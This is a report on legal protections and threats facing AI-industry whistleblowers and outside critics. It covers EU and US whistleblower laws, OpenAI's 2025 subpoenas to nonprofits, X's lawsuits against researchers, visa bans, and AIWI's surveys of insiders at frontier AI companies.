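The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, which have included breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and the staff of suppliers, provided they learned of the breach through work. They can report inside the company or to a public authority. They can also go public if an authority has not acted within three to six months, if the danger is imminent, or if a report to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or have no effect. In court, the employer has to prove that any punishment had nothing to do with the report. National law determines the compensation.

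The EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, has run a reporting channel since November 2025. Anyone can send it an encrypted report without giving a name, then return to a secure inbox to answer questions. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, though two of them advised the office on it. An employee in San Francisco can use the channel, but enforcing the EU's whistleblower directive against a Californian employer would be much harder, because employment protections generally depend on where a person works. The directive does not apply in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, though Britain has its own whistleblowing law.

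### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is a bill that would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the United States. They could report three things:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

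A reasonable belief would be enough, even if mistaken. The whistleblower could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone inside the company with authority to act. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, support the bill, mainly because it covers dangers even when no law is broken. Gitau and colleagues also support it but want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. As the bill is drafted, an employee would have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

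The bill may give employees much less time to act than it appears to. Gitau and colleagues read it as allowing at least six years to sue, but an employee must first complain to the Department of Labor under the procedures of an aviation-safety statute, which sets a 90-day deadline for complaints. If that deadline applies under the bill, an employee who spends four months looking for a lawyer will lose the claim.

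Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with five senators from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the Health committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Any single senator can block this fast procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains.

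The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators, members of Grassley's own party, blocked the fast-tracking of two AI safety bills that month. This bill may have been one of them.

National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) reports that Congress returned from Thanksgiving for the last three weeks of the session, with government funding due to expire on 12 December. By early December there was no public sign of a vote on the bill in either chamber. If it does not pass before the session ends, it lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January.

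The bill may have a better chance in the new Congress, since three of its six Senate sponsors are Democrats and that party will control both chambers. Whistleblower protection could also pass as part of a larger law. The AI framework that House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted in June 2026 included it, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

A broader federal law could also weaken the protections employees already have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports, citing Trahan's office, that the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, would replace state frontier-safety laws with federal rules. The effect on SB 53's employee protections would depend on the bill's wording. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill to override only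 less strict state laws.

### Four disclosures

The table applies these laws to four disclosures that people in and around AI companies might make. Where a statute is unclear, the entry is an interpretation of its text, because courts have had little chance to apply these laws to AI.

| Disclosure | California section 1102.5 | California SB 53 | New York section 740 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
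|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee tells a regulator of a danger that breaks no law | No | Only a covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Usually no | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Employee shares internal findings with an evaluator | No | No | No | Doubtful | No, with a possible exception for a hired auditor |
| Contractor talks to a journalist | No | No | No | Yes, if the story reveals a breach and the conditions for going public apply | No |
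| Evaluator publishes against the company's wishes | No | No | No | Possibly, on the same conditions | No |

An employee who wants to warn a regulator should look for a broken rule as well as a danger. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company has ignored its own framework, it has probably broken the law, and any employee can report that under section 1102.5, even one who isn't a covered employee under SB 53. The EU's AI Act works similarly. It imposes a duty to assess and reduce serious risks, so many dangers are also breaches. The choice of office also matters, because SB 53's list of recipients for reports of dangers that break no law includes the state attorney general but not California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects the companies' own incident reports.

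Some safety researchers share findings with evaluators as part of their daily work, and the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 describe some of their contacts this way. None of the American laws treats an outside evaluator as a protected recipient. The federal bill protects reports to anyone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate. That might include an auditor the company has hired, but many evaluators work through unpaid partnerships and may not be covered. The EU directive's preamble mentions civil society organisations as possible recipients of a public disclosure, but a confidential conversation with one is hardly public. The employee's main protection is therefore the company's permission, preferably in writing.

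Only the directive can protect a contractor who talks to a journalist. New York's law and the federal bill cover contractors, but not for disclosures to journalists. Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that the bill leaves out disclosures to the media and watchdog groups "for better or worse".

Evaluators who want to publish usually work for an organisation that has an agreement with the developer, so they are neither the developer's employees nor its contractors. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the federal bill to protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud. Two senators complained that narrow readings of the law had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to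 subsidiaries.

Even with that change, the law would protect the evaluator for reporting to an official but not for publishing a paper. It also would not require the developer to give the evaluator access to its next model.

### From a valid claim to a remedy

Under the federal bill and both California laws, an employee dismissed after a protected disclosure must prove only that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, not the sole reason. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. California law also creates a rebuttable presumption that punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include the same presumption. It helps least when a company waits to retaliate, or when a leak investigation takes longer than three months.

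Employers can usually give a reason other than retaliation for a firing, as OpenAI did when it dismissed a safety executive in January 2026. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation, and that the remaining employees will draw their own conclusion.

Anonymity makes retaliation even harder to prove. To show that a report contributed to a dismissal, an employee generally has to show that the company knew or suspected who made it. An employee may therefore need to decide early whether to rely on secrecy or on the law, because switching later means giving up the first. A dated report to the attorney general, with a copy in a lawyer's files, would preserve some secrecy and some legal protection.

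Arbitration clauses, which are common in American employment contracts, send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a jury. The hearing is usually confidential, so the public and later employees may learn nothing from even a successful case. The federal bill would stop companies from enforcing these clauses against claims brought under it. California would struggle to do the same because federal law generally overrides state restrictions on arbitration.

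Cases also take longer than many employees can wait. Under the federal bill, the Department of Labor would have 180 days to decide before the employee could go to court. A worker on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or change immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose giving a worker who files a credible complaint permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case continues.

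The money may also fall short. Gitau and colleagues put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, from self-reported data, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Whether "back pay" includes unvested shares is unsettled. If a court doubled only the cash part, a year's award would be between about $480,000 and $625,000, or roughly a normal year's pay. The doubling would then not penalize the employer, and the employee would miss any rise in the value of the shares.

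Trade-secret law is a separate risk. According to the Institute for Law & AI, since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures about dangers that break no law. A covered employee in California who sends the attorney general a test report about a lawful catastrophic risk could be protected from dismissal and still face a trade-secret claim over the report's contents.

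The federal bill might not fix this problem, because it protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and a company could argue that revealing a trade secret without immunity is unlawful. Until a court or Congress settles the question, it is safer to describe the danger and leave out technical details the official does not need.

### The argument over secrets

American law restricts who can receive a disclosure partly because frontier AI companies have valuable secrets. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's weights or methods by hiring one of the rival's employees. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research, and published details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign states reproduce it. A foreign intelligence service is also likely to find a newspaper or small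 nonprofit easier to break into than an AI company.

Supporters of whistleblower laws reply that a law can specify who may receive reports. Bullock and Arnold call it sensible that the federal bill limits reports of danger to officials and people inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a designated government office that could handle sensitive reports securely. Limiting recipients answers most of the worry about competitors, but the safety of the secrets then depends on the government's security, and some employees will not trust the administration in power.

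The secrecy argument is a much weaker reason not to protect more kinds of people. Evaluators and contractors already have the information, and letting them report to the same official as employees adds no new recipients. SB 53's exclusion of contractors and the federal bill's exclusion of most evaluators therefore need some other justification.

Going public is harder to defend. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure of unclassified information when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. They concede that American law has no precedent for protecting employees who go directly to the public. The EU directive applies a similar rule to fields such as nuclear safety and financial services, so the idea is workable. But a court that later finds the employee's fear unreasonable cannot make a published technique secret again. Protecting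 the publication of test results but not of training methods would avoid much of that harm, though it would not help when the method itself is the danger.

Whistleblower protection can also help companies keep their secrets. The federal bill would protect an employee who tells a manager that a model's weights are poorly guarded. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he gave OpenAI's board a similar warning. The bill would not have protected him for sharing a document with outside researchers.

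## Subpoenas, lawsuits and visa bans against outside critics

Outside critics have no job at the AI companies to lose, and employment law does little to protect them. Companies can still subpoena or sue them, and governments can deny them visas. The best-known case in AI began with a lawsuit to which the critics were not parties.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, sued to stop OpenAI's shift towards a for-profit structure. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid to buy the company. OpenAI countersued that April, accusing him of a "relentless" campaign of press attacks and other hostile acts meant to bring the company down while he built a competitor (OpenAI, 2025). To prove this, OpenAI began looking for others who had worked with Musk.

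### The subpoenas

A third-party subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article for The Verge, counted at least seven nonprofits that had received one from OpenAI:

- The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston;
- Encode, a policy group of three that had worked on SB 53;
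- the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, and separately its president, Max Tegmark;
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST);
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI);
- Ekō, a campaign group;
- the San Francisco Foundation, a grant-maker.

The recipients had criticised OpenAI's restructuring. Some had also worked on AI legislation.

Encode's case is the best documented because OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the list of nine requests, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Five concerned links to Musk or his associates, and two of those also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth concerned Musk's bid and any other attempt to buy OpenAI. The remaining three were much broader. They sought the identity of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts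 and dates; all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure; and all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said this meant handing over his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said the demand to him amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. Neither subpoena, as published, explicitly requests journalists' names, but complying would have revealed them because the subpoenas demanded every communication on a subject. LASST's subpoena reportedly covered two other California bills, one of them SB 1047.

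OpenAI subpoenaed some critics individually as well as their organisations. According to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, Calvin received one subpoena for Encode and one for himself in early August. A sheriff's deputy brought his to the door during dinner. Johnston was in California on 19 August when his roommate texted that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal papers. The man was from a firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston's two subpoenas, 15 pages each, eventually arrived by email. In a later interview that Landymore reported for Futurism, he called it "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address.

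Kwon replied that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time serving papers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Such visits are a normal part of litigation, and Musk's side made them too. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that process servers and investigators tried 11 times to serve OpenAI's former interim chief executive in person before a judge let them use Federal Express. She had security staff to turn them away. The home visits are poor evidence of a plan to intimidate anyone, though they may well have been intimidating.

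### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon began his defense of the subpoenas with Encode's amicus brief, a submission in which an outsider offers the court its view. The brief opposed the restructuring and so supported part of Musk's case. Kwon found it odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the brief. He added that a subpoena assigns no fault and carries no penalty, and that a group with nothing relevant could simply say so. He said the word "all" in such requests is standard, because lawyers start broad and then negotiate. He also pointed out that Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53, a bill he said OpenAI had never opposed.

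OpenAI had some reason for suspicion. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. His side told the court that few documents about the bid existed because the bidders had mostly talked rather than written (Malay Mail, 2025), which gave OpenAI a reason to look for records elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to learn whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors.

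Other grounds for the suspicion were weak. OpenAI suspected a link between Musk and CANI because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The couple behind the company said they had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Johnston said a public tax filing would have shown that The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 the previous year, which would be little for a group funded by Musk.

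Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, made the most detailed legal criticism. He wrote that an amicus is not a party to the case, and that litigants very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing amicus briefs. Encode's brief had included information about its funding. LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had filed no brief, so the explanation for subpoenaing Encode did not apply to them. Page accepted that OpenAI was entitled to evidence of harassment by Musk, provided its requests were narrow and well-founded. He was not neutral, since he had collaborated with several of the groups on an open letter, but it is a matter of record that those three filed no brief.

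Kwon also argued that these groups had campaigned against the restructuring, as Musk had, and that this raised the question of who paid them. By that reasoning, a company could demand the donor list of any critic who shared an opinion with its opponent in a lawsuit.

### What the court did

The court was at first receptive to OpenAI, and an order of 9 July 2025 treated evidence about Musk's bid as relevant, according to Quartz. In August the court said it was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" (the collection of evidence by each side in a lawsuit) that OpenAI was pursuing. On 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery into the bid and any part Meta had played in it, ruling that it had to wait (Koenig 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

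The judge's order concerned the bid, which was the subject of one of Encode's nine requests and perhaps touched two more. It did not settle whether OpenAI could demand a nonprofit's messages about a bill or information about its donors. Calvin cited the judge's criticism in his own defence, and thezvi read it too broadly, as a rebuke to the subpoenas as a whole. The Future of Life Institute received its own subpoena on 2 October, more than a month after the order.

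Encode's lawyers sent a written objection and refused to provide the private communications. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges, in which Encode's counsel denied having some materials and refused to respond about others. Discovery had closed by mid-October, with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Johnston also did not produce everything on the list.

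Meta objected to OpenAI's subpoena as "overly burdensome" and argued that OpenAI should get the documents from the people who had made the bid, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI conferred with Meta four times and then asked the court to order Meta to comply. Meta had been a plausible partner in the multibillion-dollar bid. It also had its own legal department, while a three-person group that made much the same objection relied on lawyers from outside the group.

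### How a subpoena burdens a small group

In US federal courts, a lawyer can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. The recipient then has to keep everything that might be relevant, including messages on a personal phone if the subpoena covers them. Deleting this material or ignoring the subpoena can bring penalties.

The recipient usually has 14 days to object in writing, or less if the documents are due sooner. An objection suspends the duty to hand over the disputed documents until the sender persuades a judge to order it. Johnston learned this only after finding a lawyer and comparing notes with other recipients, and a founder who didn't know it might have spent the two weeks copying emails.

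To object properly, a lawyer has to know what the group holds, so someone must search its email, chats and shared files. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the searches and detailed responses would be expensive and that asking a judge to cancel the subpoena would cost as much. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. For example, a hypothetical 40 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour would cost $20,000, more than a quarter of the most The Midas Project could have taken in during the year before its subpoena. The judge may later narrow the requests, but by then the group has already paid for the search and spent weeks on it.

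Besides the cost, subpoenas pose a danger to sources. The Midas Project had co-published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. The group's open letter to OpenAI had more than 10,000 signatures and came with private information about the signatories. A subpoena for everything about OpenAI's governance covers both the conversations and the signatories' information.

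A subpoena can expose a source even if the group has not handed over everything requested. A group that withholds a document as privileged normally has to list its date, author and recipients, and the name alone may expose the source. The groups also wrote to each other, so a former employee who had been careful with one could be identified in another's emails. A court can restrict who sees the documents, sometimes to the other side's outside lawyers. That helps, but the source still has to trust the lawyers of the company they left. Some sources will stop talking as soon as they hear about the subpoena.

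Such a list would help an employer find a leaker because it would show who had talked to critics on a private phone, which the company's own logs can't show. OpenAI has not said that it wanted the documents for this purpose, and using them this way might breach a court's restrictions, but a cautious source would still have to plan for the possibility.

The First Amendment gives critics some protection, because courts have applied its freedom of association to demands for private records. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California shielded a political campaign's internal messages from its opponents in a lawsuit. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their major donors. Thezvi argues that both decisions count against OpenAI's requests.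 But a group has to raise this defence, and it needs a lawyer to do so.

A group can limit what a subpoena exposes by having less to hand over. Encryption doesn't help, because the subpoena goes to someone who can read the messages. The group can decide in advance how long it keeps messages, leave sources' names out of its notes, keep private and work accounts apart, and find a lawyer before it needs one. Deletion has to be routine and has to stop once a lawsuit looks likely, because clearing chats after a subpoena arrives makes the group's position much worse.

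### Insurance and other after-effects

After the subpoena, Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs. Every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one said it was because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field.

This is one person's account, and insurers had an ordinary reason to refuse, since they dislike covering a customer who is already in trouble. OpenAI may not have intended or even foreseen the refusals, but that hardly matters for the threat model. A watchdog without insurance has to weigh each report against the risk of a lawsuit it can't afford to defend, and the subpoena had this effect even though it produced few documents. A group that expects to criticise large companies should buy insurance before its first dispute.

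The critics otherwise continued their work. California's governor signed SB 53 while the episode was still unfolding, and Calvin waited until then to speak publicly so as not to distract from the bill. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring, with conditions, in October 2025. OpenAI later won at trial against Musk (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026). Johnston discussed his response to the subpoena at length on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which was also subpoenaed.

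Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's advisory commission on philanthropy, called the subpoenas "distressing", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). In OpenAI's favour, the article also reports that in December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation awarded $450,000 to PICO California, a member of a coalition that had criticised the restructuring, with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to every charity.

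### Whether OpenAI meant to silence its critics

The demands and their costs are well established, since both sides agree on the text, but the purpose is disputed. Calvin believes that OpenAI used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics while legislators were still debating SB 53. Johnston suggested the company may have wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general decided. The best evidence for these claims is that OpenAI requested information about SB 53 and its own governance, neither of which it needed to search for Musk's money.

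Overbroad requests can result from poor supervision of lawyers. The journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way, but he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. OpenAI's handling of Encode's refusal fits that theory slightly better than it fits a determined effort to get the documents, though it is also consistent with OpenAI intending the subpoena itself as punishment. Kwon called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and did not blame the lawyers.

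Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected in a personal capacity, writing that "this doesn't seem great" at what he said was possibly a risk to his whole career. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought it could lose public trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy". OpenAI's instructions to its outside lawyers would probably settle the question of intent, but legal privilege is likely to keep them private. A threat model doesn't need to establish intent, because small critics face the same legal costs whether the sender was malicious, suspicious or careless.

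### X's lawsuits against its researchers

Grimmelmann compared the subpoenas to Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X, formerly Twitter. A lawsuit puts more pressure on a critic than a subpoena does, because the critic becomes a defendant and risks having to pay damages as well as legal fees.

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in the summer of 2023, after the group published research on hate speech on the platform. The company said that CCDH had violated its terms by collecting data and had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, partly under a California law against lawsuits that target speech. He wrote, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X appealed.

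In November 2023 X sued Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog that had published screenshots of big brands' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X said the group had manipulated its accounts to produce pairings that ordinary users almost never saw. Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas found the claims strong enough to proceed and ordered Media Matters to hand over information about its donors, but an appeals court suspended the order in October 2024. Media Matters laid off staff that year, and the New York Times reported in 2025 that the group's legal costs had reached about $15 million.

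The two cases suggest that the choice of court can matter as much as the research. CCDH was out of the trial court within eight months. Media Matters was paying lawyers for far longer, though X had not had to prove anything to a jury. A subpoena can also be harder to answer than it looks. California law lets the target of a speech-related lawsuit ask for early dismissal and recover its legal fees, but a nonprofit that receives a subpoena has no lawsuit to dismiss. It can ask a judge to make the sender pay for an undue burden, though it has to pay a lawyer to make that request.

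### Visa bans and travel limits

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans. The others were Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid, and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, accused them of organised efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions.

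The government argued that a country can decide which foreigners to admit, and that people abroad were using European regulators to change what Americans could say online. The groups answered that they document abuse and falsehoods, and that barring people for research is itself censorship. American law lets the secretary of state exclude a foreigner whose presence would have serious consequences for foreign policy, even if the person has committed no crime, so the legal question does not depend on which side is right about censorship.

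A person's chance of resisting a visa ban depends heavily on where they live. Ahmed is British but was a permanent resident of the United States, with an American wife and child. He sued, and on 25 December a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The four in Europe had little chance of similar protection, because American courts rarely review visa refusals for people abroad.

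All five had worked on social media, not AI safety, but the government's reasoning would easily extend to a European who urges the EU AI Office to enforce the AI Act against an American developer. A related measure could affect AI companies' own staff. Reuters reported in early December 2025 that the State Department had told consular officers to check H-1B visa applicants for past work in content moderation, fact-checking or online safety. Many people who work on the misuse of AI models began in those jobs. A threat model for a researcher who isn't an American citizen should include the right to enter the country among the assets to protect, along with passwords and sources.

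China has reportedly restricted foreign travel by its own AI workers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the US might have them detained as bargaining chips, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at American request in 2018. The Information reported in March 2025 that the AI company DeepSeek had limited some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports.

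Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a measure aimed at critics. American companies also want to protect their secrets, and the strictest protections RAND has described for them include limits on researchers' travel. Even so, a would-be whistleblower whose employer holds their passport can't leave the country before speaking out, and needs the employer's permission to attend the foreign conferences where safety researchers meet.

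## What insiders report about fear, retaliation and physical danger

Dismissals, subpoenas and visa bans happen to people who have already spoken out, while insiders who keep quiet leave no court records. Evidence of what these insiders know and fear therefore comes mainly from surveys and interviews. Much of it comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders at frontier AI companies.

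### What staff know about reporting channels

In August 2025, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described early results of its first survey on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI had sent a separate link to staff at each company through its own contacts, and later published an open invitation. It did not collect names. Of those who answered, 55% worked for a company that claimed to have an internal whistleblowing policy, but they did not know it existed or where to find it. More than 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk, and none felt confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

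Koch did not say how many people answered, and the percentages mean little without that number. If all ten people in a random sample give the same answer, up to a quarter of the workforce could still disagree with them, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 people, that share falls to about 3%. AIWI's sample was also not random, since people who answer a whistleblower group's survey probably care more than most about whistleblowing. They may be more distrustful of their employers than their colleagues are, but they are also more likely to have looked for the policy, so an even larger share of their colleagues could be unaware of it.

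The 55% figure may also be out of date, because it comes from a time when OpenAI was the only one of six companies AIWI tracked that had published its policy. Late in 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI widened its policy after AIWI sent OpenAI's leaders a critique, and the new version was the most comprehensive at any frontier company. Koch told Transformer that one company, which he would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

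AIWI also interviewed current and former employees and contractors. AIWI's *AI Companies* says that a large share did not know of their company's reporting system or did not understand it, but gives no count. One insider expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". *AI Companies* attributes this remark to the survey, while *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI's post on the forum LessWrong, attributes it to an insider AIWI had spoken to, so the survey and the interviews may partly overlap. Koch said on the podcast that AIWI had rephrased such quotes, so the remark is one person's view in AIWI's words.

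A former insider told AIWI that managers learned automatically when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, an employee can draw attention just by finding out how to report. If the company publishes its policy, anyone can read it at home without alerting a manager.

Some of what AIWI heard was more reassuring. Koch said many insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still believed their companies would fix a glaring problem, and AIWI's forum post mentions an "okay" impression of at least one company's system. Insiders' doubts were mostly about unclear cases. One senior safety team member said uncertainty about a risk's severity was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated that barrier lower, though Koch cautioned that this might be because AIWI had talked to few people.

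A later AIWI survey, designed with Coventry University, is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents need not name their employer. To screen out impostors, AIWI asks questions that only real insiders should be able to answer and looks for contradictory responses. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. These statements are hard to reconcile, and any such survey faces a similar difficulty because checking that respondents are genuine makes them less anonymous.

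A study of the wider industry also found people keeping safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations, according to *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). "AI workers" can mean almost anyone in the industry, so the finding is weak evidence about frontier companies in particular.

In September 2026, staff at those companies seemed to be growing bolder. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on interviews with a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, who described colleagues organising in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Six of the interviewees said some staff were urging top executives to pause development. People who talk to reporters are probably less afraid than their colleagues, and these interviews took place before OpenAI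 dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October.

### A tester's account

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, reports facing retaliation as an external evaluator. In late 2022 he joined OpenAI's "red team" for GPT-4, outsiders who tried to make the unreleased model misbehave. He found the model's safety version trivially easy to break, and OpenAI's staff would not answer his questions. He consulted friends in AI safety, then took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board.

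Labenz says OpenAI removed him from the programme on the grounds that he had talked to people outside the company. He had also begun working with METR and asked whether he could continue. By his account, OpenAI replied that when deciding whether to renew METR's access, it would consider whom METR worked with and whether those people could be trusted. Labenz called this "a pretty overt threat".

Labenz admits that he discussed an unreleased model with outsiders, and many companies would drop a tester for that. He also says OpenAI had better safeguards than it had told him about. He has given money to AIWI, so he is not neutral, but his account has some weight because it includes facts that favour the company. He found those three months consuming even though he had no salary or shares at risk. If he describes the pressure on METR accurately, it would also have given other evaluators a reason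 to avoid him.

### AIWI's collection of cases

AIWI has found more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies. By March 2026 it had published 22 of them, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous sources. It relied on public information and asked the whistleblowers to review the case studies, but did not contact the companies.

The six named cases had very different endings:

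- Shane Jones, who complained that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures, still works at Microsoft.
- Lukasz Krupski raised safety problems at Tesla in Norway. According to AIWI, he then faced surveillance and sanctions. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, and remains unemployed.
- Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. AIWI says Google pushed her out, while Google said she had resigned.
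- Jack Poulson objected to a Google product that he feared would help an authoritarian government watch its citizens, and Google ended the project.
- Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook influenced European and British laws on online platforms.
- Daniel Kokotajlo and the other "Right to Warn" signatories influenced SB 53.

AIWI reports that all six cases affected the company concerned, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that nobody noticed could hardly have entered the collection. Only some of the six cases involved risks from frontier AI.

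The 16 anonymous cases come from 30 that AIWI tracked between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* argues that anonymous disclosures that year outnumbered all the named cases it had documented across nearly a decade. The comparison is shaky because most of the anonymous cases are news stories, based on anywhere from one source to more than 30. One case concerns OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics, several of whom spoke under their own names. Another, about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, drew on senior officials. AIWI's overview attributes six of the 16 cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list contains seven and six, respectively.

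AIWI credits the anonymous stories with real consequences. For example, Meta revised its rules on chatbots and children after Reuters published an internal document. The collection contains almost no information about what happened to the sources, so readers can't tell from it whether anonymity protected them.

### The study of 30 whistleblowers

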